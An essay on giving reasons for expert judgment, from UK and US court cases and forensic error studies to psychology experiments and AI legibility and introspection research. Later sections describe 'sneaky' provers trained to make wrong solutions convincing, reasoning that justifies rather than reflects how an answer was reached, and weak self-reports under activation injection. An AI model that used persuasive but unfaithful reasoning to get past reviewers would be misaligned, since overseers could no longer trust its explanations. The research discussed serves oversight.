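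The other premises are weaker than they look. Being unable to explain a judgment does not show that someone is an expert, so people who cannot explain theirs need other evidence of skill. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but people who cannot meet a condition for doing something may still have to stop doing it, just as a pilot who fails an eyesight test is barred from flying despite having done nothing wrong.

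### The dental institute's rating

The Institute of Dental Surgery, a college of the University of London, was the only institution in the UK devoted entirely to postgraduate dentistry. In December 1992 the Universities Funding Council, which distributed government money, rated its research 2 on a five-point scale. According to the High Court's judgment in *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), each institution listed up to two publications and two other pieces of public work per researcher, and a panel of typically five to eight specialists, with a few advisers, judged their quality. A low rating meant less public money and could put off outside funders. The council gave no reasons for the Institute's rating, and the Institute challenged it in court.

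The council replied that nobody could break down the panel's view, because it had been an aggregate from the start, and that trying to explain it would undermine the whole purpose of peer review. *Judgement day for dentistry experts* (Evans, 1995) quotes Mr Justice Sedley's response that it would take a great deal more to persuade the court that distinguished academics "cannot assign reasons for their own judgement". Each member must have had reasons for an initial rating, and could have offered them in discussion and revised them after hearing the others.

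Sedley also noted that the panel had not agreed on any criteria. If the members had scored each submission on the same criteria before and after discussing it, they would already have had reasons to give when somebody asked. Some of what the council presented as inexpressible therefore resulted from how it had organised the work.

The Institute still lost. Alongside the purposes of reasons described earlier, Sedley listed drawbacks, which *The age of reasons* (Dobson, 2007) quotes in full. A duty to give reasons may burden decision-makers, make a divided panel look unanimous, and invite fault-finders to look for new grounds of challenge in the reasons. It may also "call for the articulation of sometimes inexpressible value judgments". So Sedley thought some value judgments could not be expressed, but he treated this as one consideration to weigh against others.

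Oxford University Press' *Reasons* explains how Sedley weighed whether a decision requires reasons. Some decisions routinely require them because of their nature and impact, as when a minister fixes a prisoner's minimum term. Others require them only if something about the particular decision calls for an explanation. For example, a dismissed prison officer was entitled to reasons because an appeal board awarded him less than half of what an employment tribunal would have. Sedley held that fairness alone does not require reasons for an informed exercise of academic judgment. The Institute therefore had to show that its rating of 2 looked aberrant, and it failed to do so.

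The exception for aberrant decisions is hard to use. Without knowing how the panel had reached the rating, the Institute had to persuade judges who were not dentists that it looked wrong. The judges might have noticed if the panel had given the lowest rating to a world-famous department, but they could not have told a 2 that should have been a 3 from a correct 2.

### "Other applications were preferred"

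The Court of Appeal approved Sedley's list in 2003. The Asha Foundation had applied for lottery money to build a multi-faith community centre in Harrow, a £10 million project according to Estates Gazette's *Asha Foundation fails in bid for lottery funding*. The Millennium Commission refused, saying only that the application was less attractive than others.

According to the Law Gazette's *Law reports*, the judges held that the Millennium Commission must give details if an application fails its eligibility rules. If it has compared several eligible applications, it need only record that it preferred others. The summary *Regina (Asha Foundation) v Millenium Commission* adds that when a committee decides by majority, it would not normally help to set out each member's view.

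The judges relied on the burden of explaining every comparison and did not find that the commissioners were unable to explain their preferences. The burden is a more honest reason than the shield argument, but the foundation, which already knew that the commission preferred other applications, still could not find out whether someone had misread its budget.

Claims of academic judgment protect institutions less when part of the dispute is about facts. In the Court of Appeal's *Persaud, R (on the application of) v Cambridge University* (2001), an astronomy student challenged the university's refusal to let her resume her PhD. An unnamed senior academic had reported that her research had no viable future, and nobody had warned her of this criticism. The judges quashed the decision. They accepted that students have no general right to dispute a purely academic judgment. But whether she had attended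 the laboratory often enough was a question of fact, and in the special circumstances of her case she should have had a chance to question the assessor's impartiality and expertise.

North American judges also defer to academics. The US Supreme Court has said that judges may overturn an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted norms that the faculty cannot have exercised professional judgment. Ngariss (2025) reports that a Canadian court rejected a foreign-trained dentist's complaint that an examining board had given no reasons.

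More is at stake when doctors treat someone by force. In *Wooder v Feggetter* (2002), a second doctor had confirmed that a patient should receive an antipsychotic drug against his will. The Court of Appeal held that the patient was entitled to that doctor's reasons, unless disclosing them was likely to cause serious harm. The judges required reasons because the patient's liberty was at stake, even though it is surely no easier to explain why a patient needs a drug than why a research paper is mediocre.

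Judges have also become more willing to ask for reasons when less is at stake. *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (Public Law for Everyone, 2017) discusses a case in which a council committee approved a football stadium on protected land against its planning officer's advice. The judges accepted that the decision was not aberrant, but required reasons because it went against established policy. One judge was "strongly attracted" to a rule that officials should always give reasons unless their reasoning is already clear, though he did not adopt it. In the Dover case, the UK Supreme Court endorsed the result.

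### A detective's hunch

In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court refused to accept claims of inexpressible expertise from the police. Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective with 39 years in the police, noticed two men on a street corner. He could not say exactly why he first noticed them, only that they "didn't look right". He kept watching and saw them take turns walking past a shop and peering through its window, about a dozen times in total. They also conferred with a third man. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he approached them and asked for their names. When he got only a mumbled answer, he patted one of them down and felt a pistol.

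The Supreme Court upheld the search, but not because of McFadden's first impression. An inarticulate hunch is not enough, and an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that, together with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion. The officer's experience still counts, because a detective may see the significance of a dozen trips past a window when a passer-by would not.

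McFadden was free to watch people on a hunch, since anybody may look at people in the street. By the time he touched anyone, he could describe what had made him suspicious. Officers can always follow the rule, because one who cannot explain a suspicion only has to refrain from searching. Sometimes a skilled officer will have to let an armed robber walk away. The judges accepted this because, without stated facts, a court cannot tell trained perception from dislike of somebody's appearance.

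### Taking the expert's word for it

Expert witnesses in American federal courts face a similar demand. In *General Electric v Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had smoked blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs in the equipment he repaired. His experts cited, among other things, experiments in which researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses. The trial judge excluded their opinion and the Supreme Court agreed, saying that judges need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, or bare say-so. The experts had cited studies but could not explain how these supported their conclusion about a man exposed to much smaller amounts.

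*Kumho Tire v Carmichael* (1999) held that a judge's duty to check the reliability of expert evidence also covers experts who rely on experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger. Dennis Carlson, an experienced tyre analyst, looked at the tyre, felt it, and concluded that it had been defective. He used four signs to tell whether an owner had misused a tyre, and blamed a defect if he found fewer than two. This tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. Carlson found some evidence of several of the signs but thought it too slight to count. He could not say whether the tyre had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his evidence, because nothing showed that his inspection was precise enough for the distinctions he drew.

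The judges did not reject tacit skill itself. They mentioned a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff, and suggested asking whether other people in the field would accept the tester's methods. An even better check would be to have the tester identify scents from unlabelled bottles, since anyone can count the correct answers even though the tester may be unable to describe how two scents differ.

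### When examiners took the test

For decades, forensic examiners worked largely without checks on their judgments. They compared hairs, fingerprints or bullets by eye and told juries whether two samples came from the same source. Their main support for these conclusions was their training and long experience.

In 2015 the FBI published early results from a review of its examiners' testimony about hair, which it conducted with the Justice Department and two organisations that represent defendants. Examiners had given evidence against the defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed by then, and had made scientifically unsupported statements in 257 of them (96 per cent). Those 268 trials included 35 defendants who were sentenced to death, 33 of whom had faced such statements. Some examiners had implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Others had cited the number of hairs they had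 examined in their careers as evidence that they were right.

The review's 96 per cent figure reflects overstatements, not wrong matches. An FBI study from 2002 gives a better idea of the examiners' accuracy. DNA tests showed that 9 of 80 hairs they had matched under the microscope, or 11 per cent, came from somebody else. The examiners probably had some skill, but much less than juries were told.

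In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several methods of this kind. It accepted that examiners might be unable to explain how they reach a conclusion, and asked for "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners samples from known sources and count their mistakes. PCAST found few good ones. The table shows how often examiners who reached a definite conclusion wrongly matched samples from different sources.

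| Study | False matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (FBI) | 6 of 3,628 | about 1 in 600 |
| Fingerprints (Miami-Dade police) | 42 of 995 | about 1 in 24 |
| Firearms (Ames Laboratory) | 22 of 1,443 | about 1 in 66 |

Many of the Miami errors may have been clerical. PCAST judged fingerprint comparison valid, provided that juries hear about the errors. It thought that one good study was not enough to validate firearms comparison. Bite-mark comparison did far worse, because examiners could not agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST concluded that neither experience nor good professional practice can substitute for evidence that a method works.

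The Justice Department rejected much of the report, but its rules now forbid its examiners to claim that their methods are infallible, or to cite the number of comparisons they have made as a direct measure of their accuracy. A later study of 173 firearms examiners found false-match rates below 1 per cent, though critics object that it did not count the many "inconclusive" answers as errors. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner should not have testified, without caveats, that bullets came from a particular gun. Later that year an amendment to the federal rules made it clearer that whoever calls an expert must show that the opinion is probably reliable.

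### Reasons made to order

Requiring everyone to give reasons also has risks. After *Terry*, police officers learned which reasons courts would accept. New York's police made about 4.4 million street stops between 2004 and mid-2012 and recorded their grounds on a form with boxes for reasons such as "furtive movements". Officers frisked people in about half of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5 per cent of those frisks. Nearly every form gave a reason, but the reasons were evidently poor guides to who was armed. A ticked box also didn't show whether the officer had acted on prejudice or skilled observation.

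Officials also write reasons after the event. Dobson describes a government minister who reinstated dismissed firefighters "in the interests of justice", a phrase the judge called "wholly uninformative". The minister's department produced fuller reasons a year later, with no record from the time of the decision to support them. The judge refused to rely on these later reasons because he could not be sure they were the actual ones, though he did not question anyone's honesty.

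The High Court also accepted a late explanation in *Nash v Chelsea College Of Art & Design* (2001). In June 2000, a college had rejected a student's appeal over her grades without answering her main points. It answered them in October, in a letter from the head of the college, who had not sat on the appeal committee. Mr Justice Stanley Burnton assumed that lawyers had helped draft the letter. He accepted it after considerable hesitation, partly because the committee's chairman had approved it. The Court of Appeal's *Nash v Chelsea College Of Art & Design* (2002) records that everyone who took the decision later confirmed the reasons.

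They may well have been right. But Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers sincerely gave reasons that had not influenced their choices, and a committee member who reads a well-drafted letter more than a year after the decision could do the same. Asking sooner would help. So would accepting "I don't know" as an answer, because an expert who expects to be penalized for saying it has a strong motive to give a better-sounding answer.

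Requiring experts to state their reasons also favours those who are more articulate. A newly qualified nurse may recite the textbook signs of infection fluently, while a colleague with twenty years on the ward says only that the baby looks wrong. A doctor who acts only on stated reasons will listen to the less reliable nurse. Burnton made some allowance for this in *Nash*. Dobson reports that he thought courts should expect less clarity and completeness from occasional tribunal members who are not lawyers than from people who do such work regularly.

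### Signs of a real skill

If experts cannot give reasons, or their reasons may be invented, other people can still look for evidence that the skill exists. The simplest check is to present the same case twice without telling the expert. When researchers gave fingerprint examiners some of the same prints again after about seven months, the examiners repeated roughly 90 per cent of their definite conclusions. Firearms examiners who looked again at bullets from different guns were less consistent, choosing the same one of five possible conclusions about two-thirds of the time. This check can expose experts who are improvising, but it is unlikely to expose those who rely on a simple prejudice, because they can easily give the same answer twice.

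Agreement between experts is better evidence, if they work separately. A second firearms examiner who looked at such bullets agreed with the first less than a third of the time. The funding council could have asked two panels to rate the dental institute without consulting each other. Nobody can look up the true quality of research, so agreement may be the best evidence of it. As with skating judges, agreement counts for less if all the panellists trained in the same few places.

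A real skill can usually be taught, even by people who cannot describe it. Chick-sexers pass theirs on in weeks, and the trainees' accuracy is easy to measure because the chicks' sex becomes obvious as they grow. Someone who only pretends to have a skill can teach vocabulary and a confident manner, but their pupils will not become more accurate. A certificate from other practitioners therefore proves little on its own, as with the certified bite-mark examiners who disagreed about what was a bite.

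Genuine experts should also be willing to take a fair test. They may have good grounds to refuse a particular one, as a nurse might object to judging babies from photographs, which don't show movement. But they should then be able to suggest a fairer one, and an expert who rejects every test is asking for trust without offering evidence. Routine police work can provide such a test if someone records what each search finds. The New York forms contained little information about why officers had stopped anyone, but they did record search results, which made it possible to count how often a frisk turned up a weapon.

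## What it costs in performance to require reasons

Experts whose skill has passed a fair test may still object that explaining it would make them worse at their work. Some evidence supports them. Psychologists have found that people do worse at certain tasks after putting them into words, though people who expect to justify themselves can also judge better. Researchers have since measured a similar drop in performance in AI systems trained to show checkable reasoning.

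### Reasons for liking a jam

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett had argued that people misreport their reasons. Wilson later asked whether looking for reasons could also make judgments worse. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to JoVE, a publisher of videos of scientific experiments, trained tasters had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, so they differed in quality. Students who analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than students who simply rated them. The correlation with the experts' ratings was under 0.2 for the first group and about 0.6 for the second, according to JoVE.

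In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler concluded that looking for reasons had drawn students' attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute had made the courses seem more alike. If they are right, having to comment under twenty headings on an official form could make a clear judgment less clear.

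The "expert opinion" about courses came from student evaluations, and someone who disagrees with a panel about jam isn't necessarily wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, raised this objection themselves and ran an experiment to meet it. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, such as one of a cat on a rope. About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies. Each then chose a poster to keep. In the group that gave no reasons, 20 of 21 chose a painting, compared with 14 of 22 in the group that gave reasons. When the researchers telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choices.

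The women knew that nobody would collect their reasons, so the effect did not depend on pleasing a reader. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a person who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that haystacks are dull, and may then come to think less of the painting. The old preference returns once the person forgets the reason.

These were small studies of students with no particular training in jam or art. In earlier research on political attitudes, Wilson and other colleagues had found that giving reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics but not of people who knew a lot. The knowledgeable people thought of reasons that fitted what they already felt. Giving reasons may therefore do less harm to the judgment of a specialist who learned the vocabulary of a trade along with its skills than it did to the students'.

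### Describing a face or a putt

Schooler had already found a similar effect on memory. In experiments that he and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were much worse at picking him out of a line-up. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

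Later experiments found smaller effects, so dozens of laboratories repeated the work to a common plan. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) describes how the plan accidentally reversed two tasks, so participants wrote their descriptions straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes. After a laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of the 31 teams ran the experiment again in the intended order.

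| When participants described the robber | Fall in correct identifications, 1990 | Fall in 2014 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, with a delay before the line-up | 22 points | 4.0 points (0.9 to 7.2) |
| 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | 25 points | 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5) |

Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, called the results unequivocal support for the existence of the effect. That is fair, but the effect depends heavily on timing. The two versions of the experiment differ in how long people waited both before and after describing the robber, so we don't yet know which delay matters. If the harm comes from describing a face just before the line-up, most police witnesses will be unaffected, because they usually give their descriptions well before that.

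Part of the loss may also come from caution. When people who had described the robber failed to pick him out, they were more likely than the others to say that he was absent and less likely to accuse an innocent man. Saying that he was absent was always a mistake because he was in every line-up, but the same caution would help in a real line-up without the culprit.

In 2008, Flegal and Anderson found a comparable effect on a physical skill. They had 80 golfers, half of them more skilled, putt until they sank three balls in a row. The golfers then spent five minutes either describing what they had done or doing an unrelated verbal task, and tried again to sink three in a row. Among the more skilled players, those who had described their putting needed about twice as many putts as those who had not. Describing it made no significant difference to the less skilled players.

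Polanyi's pianist was paralysed by concentrating on the movements while playing, but these golfers described their movements between attempts. So a surgeon with another operation in ten minutes might reasonably ask to explain the previous one later.

The better golfers in the study were keen amateurs. In the University of St Andrews' *Putting off the perfect putt?*, Anderson says that people with long practice at describing what they perceive seem unharmed by it, and that professionals who often talk about their technique might be less susceptible to harm. *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, in which golfers thought aloud, also found evidence that skilled players rely on conscious planning and analysis. Explaining a skill may therefore do the most damage to people who perform it well but have little practice talking about it. Many experienced nurses probably fit that description, and the remedy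 would be more practice at explaining.

### When people expect to answer for a judgment

Philip Tetlock, who also tested the political forecasters mentioned earlier, has spent much of his career studying people who, unlike the jam tasters and golfers, have to convince others. In his experiments in the 1980s, people who expected to have to justify a judgment about a legal case remembered the evidence better and did not give undue weight to what they heard first. In another experiment, people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to have to justify their predictions were more accurate and had a more realistic idea of how likely they were to be right.

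Tetlock's explanation is that people try to anticipate objections when they do not know their audience's views and have not yet committed to a position. When they do know those views, the easiest course is to agree. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Holding them accountable did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to favour whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

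According to Hall (2015), Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the field in 1999 and found that accountability can weaken or amplify cognitive biases. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical.

People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for whether it proved right (outcome accountability). Most earlier researchers preferred process accountability, because people who are told only to get results may become anxious and cling to failing plans. But these researchers had mostly tested people in single sessions, on tasks where following good practice fairly reliably leads to good results.

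*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test. More than a thousand volunteers spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Those held accountable for their process had to apply a set of guidelines, such as looking up how often similar events had happened.

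Forecasters held accountable only for their accuracy did better than those held accountable only for their process, and the gap widened over time. However, people who read what the process group had written made better forecasts as a result. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because forecasters who must defend their thinking have a motive to put their tacit knowledge into a form others can use. Requiring reasons therefore made individual forecasters somewhat less accurate, but improvements in their colleagues' forecasts made up for some of that loss.

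A forecaster learns within months whether a missile was launched, but judges rarely get such clear feedback. People therefore cannot be held accountable for outcomes in much of the work for which the law requires reasons.

The experiments conflict less than they seem to. Describing a judgment made performance worse when the judgment depended on taste, sight or touch, when the person had few good words for it, and when the next attempt came soon afterwards. Expecting to justify a judgment helped when people could reason about the evidence in words and did not know which answer their audience wanted. Councillors who weigh houses against a landscape are in the second situation, so it is sensible for them to give their reasons before the vote, as set out in the code of practice. A nurse looking at a baby is closer to the first. A hospital could ask the nurse to record how worried they are before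 anyone asks why, as the Flemish doctors recorded their gut feelings before the test results arrived.

### Machines that show their work

Some automated systems can be fully transparent without losing accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this is common with structured data, meaning tables with clearly defined columns, such as age or number of past offences. One of her examples was a rule of a few lines that predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. It used only age, sex and previous offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose makers kept its workings secret. Rudin added that people who can read a model can also find mistakes in it and in its data, which may eventually make the readable version more accurate. The simple formulas that outperformed clinicians in Meehl's review support her argument. It is weaker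 for photographs and prose, which are not structured in this way.

Language models can write out their reasoning, but it is not always legible, meaning easy for a person or a weaker system to follow and check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

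The researchers then tried to train for legibility directly, using a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover practises two roles. As a helpful prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" one it earns them for incorrect solutions that do.
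3. A fresh verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the sneaky ones, and the prover starts again against it.

Ideally, the helpful prover would always produce correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and the verifier would reject every incorrect solution that any similar prover could devise (soundness). Real models only approach this ideal, and the training failed when the verifier was far too small or as large as the prover.

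With a suitable verifier, people found the helpful solutions easier to judge over successive rounds, even though the training had used only a small model to check them. By the end, the prover's solutions were as legible as at the start and considerably more accurate. But the prover solved about 60 per cent of the problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved about 80 per cent. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

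Kirchner and colleagues compared legible solutions to the written opinions that courts publish to earn trust. The comparison is apt because, as they also acknowledge, legibility concerns whether a reader can check a solution, regardless of how the model reached it. A legible solution gives reasons that justify the answer, which may or may not be the reasons that led the model to it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used this distinction to avoid most of the tax. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and a second, the translator, to turn the solver's work into a proof that a small verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and was rewarded for convincing proofs of right answers and penalised for convincing proofs of wrong ones. The solver got 57.0 per cent of school mathematics problems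 right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 per cent. A single model that they trained in roughly the 2024 way got 22.3 per cent right.

Kim and Lee point out that the single model had to write its proof without reasoning privately first, which could partly explain why it scored worse than the solver and translator together. They also used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Still, pairing a solver with a translator resembles a sensible division of labour between an expert and a colleague who writes well. But the translator can produce a sound argument that had nothing to do with the solver's decision, which is also the weakness of the letter that lawyers probably helped to draft for the head of Chelsea College.

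### Whether a weaker model can carry on

The prover in the 2024 experiments was a single model trained in an unusual way. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested the legibility of 12 openly available models as their makers had released them. They collected 84,396 written chains of reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They then gave a much weaker model the first part of a chain and let it try to finish the problem. To make the comparison fair, they used only problems that all 12 models had solved.

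Their main measure, called transfer utility, is the weaker models' average success over all the points at which the researchers cut the chain:

$$U_T = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu_T(x)$$

Here *X* is the set of cutting points (2 per cent of the way through, 4 per cent and so on up to 100), and *μ*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) is the share of problems that the weaker models got right after reading the first *x* per cent of model *T*'s reasoning. A model scores well if its early steps help the weaker models.

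More accurate models tended to score lower on transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81 per cent of the problems but came 11th out of 12 on this measure. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that efficient models skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Human experts also leave out most of their critical decisions when they teach novices.

Kimi-K2-Thinking was one exception to this pattern. It was among the most accurate models, at 70 per cent, and came first for transfer utility, so a capable model need not be hard to follow. But its chains were long and repetitive, and longer chains generally scored higher. Unlike a small language model, a human judge might lose interest when reading thousands of words of repetitive reasoning. The researchers did not test people, and they left out the leading commercial models because their makers release only summaries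 of the reasoning.

Transfer utility did help predict whether weak models could check the reasoning as well as continue it. In mathematics, the weak checkers raised fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility. When the models being checked made mistakes of their own, the checkers scored only 0.47 out of 1 on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, compared with 0.63 on that of the smaller and less accurate GPT-OSS-20B. On the science questions, the advantage of legible reasoning disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the checkers did not know enough science to tell whether even clearly written claims were correct.

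### How much accuracy is worth giving up

A less accurate system can leave fewer uncorrected errors if reviewers catch more of them. Suppose an opaque system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 95 per cent of them right. Reviewers catch 20 per cent of its 50 errors, leaving 40. A legible system gets only 90 per cent right, but reviewers can follow its reasons and catch 70 per cent of its 100 errors, leaving 30. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with any others.

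If *a* is the share of decisions that are right and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, the share of decisions left wrong is (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). The legible system (L) leaves fewer errors than the opaque one (O) if:

$$(1-a_L)(1-c_L) < (1-a_O)(1-c_O)$$

Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*<sub>O</sub>)(1 − *c*<sub>L</sub>) gives:

$$\frac{1-a_L}{1-a_O} < \frac{1-c_O}{1-c_L}$$

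The left side is the ratio of the legible system's errors to the other system's, which is 2 in the example. The right side is 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.7. The legible system would therefore keep its advantage until its accuracy fell to about 86.7 per cent. If its accuracy stays at 90 per cent, it keeps its advantage as long as reviewers catch more than 60 per cent of its errors.

The 2024 legibility tax was about this large, since falling from 80 to 60 per cent accuracy also doubles the number of errors. If checkers caught 20 per cent of the opaque model's errors, they would again have to catch more than 60 per cent of the legible model's. They would also need to supply the right answers to the sums, not just spot the mistakes.

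The condition also shows when legibility is not worth a loss of accuracy. If reviewers can catch errors as well from the results as from the reasons, the right side equals 1, and nothing offsets the lost accuracy. For example, people can tell whether a chess program wins without an explanation of its moves.

The sum ignores correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If *f* is the share of correct decisions they overturn, the total left wrong becomes:

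$$(1-a)(1-c) + af$$

The legible system makes 900 correct decisions, and it loses its advantage if reviewers wrongly overturn more than ten of them and none of the opaque system's. This could easily happen, because fuller reasons give a determined critic more to attack, as Sedley warned. But reviewers may also overturn a good decision because they cannot see why it is good. If they wrongly overturn 2 per cent of each system's correct decisions, the opaque system ends with 59 errors and the legible one with 48.

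Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A system that gives reasons but leaves 30 patients dead is worse than one that gives no reasons and leaves 40 appointments late. Reviewing takes time, so on a ward where treatment cannot wait, a reviewer may catch a mistake only after it has harmed the patient.

The catch rate is the hardest figure to know in advance. As the sneaky prover improved, people got worse at spotting the flaws in its solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of their study had design faults. A system that learns to convince its reviewers could therefore lower the catch rate while its reasons seem to get better. An institution could measure the rate by planting known errors in the material that reviewers check, much as researchers tested forensic examiners with samples from known sources.

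## Whether AI systems can report what guides their answers

A language model can write a proof that readers can check, even if the proof had nothing to do with how the model found its answer. The proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the answer is right. But a reviewer who suspects a hidden bias or a forbidden shortcut needs to know how the model produced the answer, and has to either ask the model or have researchers examine its internal workings.

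### A tacit knower that researchers can replay

A trained neural network is more like Polanyi's skilled performers than a rulebook. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights bit by bit to improve the outputs. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a rash or finishing a rhyme, and the skill exists only in the weights. When the network runs, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which hold the intermediate results.

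A network can therefore do a task well even when its builders cannot say how, and its own explanations may not help. But researchers with a copy of the network can save every activation, run the same input again, and change one thing to see what difference it makes. Nobody can do this with a nurse, and Nisbett and Wilson could not show a shopper the same stockings again without the shopper remembering the first visit. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question that includes the words "Hint: B". If researchers delete the hint and the answer changes, the hint influenced the answer, whether or not the model's explanation mentioned it.

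A person's thought processes are lost once they are over. The recording removes that problem, but it consists of billions of numbers, which somebody still has to put into words to produce an explanation.

### What counts as introspection

Models readily explain themselves when asked, because they have trained on a great deal of text in which people do the same. A fluent explanation is therefore what anyone should expect whether or not the model has any access to its own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspection:

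1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a neural network because training taught it the phrase is accurate but fails this condition.
3. The influence stays inside the model. Working out the state by rereading its own earlier output does not count, just as people who infer from their shaky handwriting that they are nervous are not introspecting.
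4. The model represents the fact that it is in that state before describing it. If something pushes a model towards the word "love" and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, it has not met this condition.

Models often fail the first condition. They sometimes claim knowledge they lack, and Lindsey notes that they can misdescribe how they do calculations. A model might give the schoolbook method of carrying digits, regardless of what its activations had done. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made the same kind of mistake. In both cases, an intelligent outsider could have given the same explanation. With the model, though, researchers can compare the explanation with what happened inside it.

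### Injecting a concept

Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and tested them by altering their activations and asking whether they detected the change. He first had to find a pattern of activations that represents a concept. For text in capital letters, he took a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activations on a comparison prompt. For a more systematic test, he chose 50 words at random, recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by each word, and subtracted the average for other words.

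He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials he added one of the patterns to its activations as it read the question and answered. To succeed, the model had to give a coherent answer that said yes and identified the concept before it had written the word itself.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the pattern was injected at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same patterns did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes does not explain its successes. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

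These rates make a yes much more informative than a no. Suppose that researchers inject a concept in half of all trials and that every failure is a denial. After a denial, the chance that there was an injection is:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

The denial lowers the probability that something improper influenced the model only from 50 to 44 per cent, so a reviewer should take little reassurance from a no from a model like this. A yes would be much stronger evidence. About 87 per cent of yes answers would be correct even if the true rate of false alarms were 3 per cent, which 100 clean trials cannot rule out.

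Lindsey also tested whether models can report their intentions. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident. But if he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from just before the word, the model said it was intentional. This was false, but it suggests that the model's answer depended on its earlier activations, not just on whether the word fitted. The result also shows that somebody with access to a model's activations can make it claim a decision it never made.

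The ability depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

### Noticing that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results do not show self-monitoring. In Lindsey's main test, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only that its state was unusual would score just as well. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activation values grew too large could also be right most of the time.

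To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. Opus 4.1 might have done better, but the researchers could not test the Claude models because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

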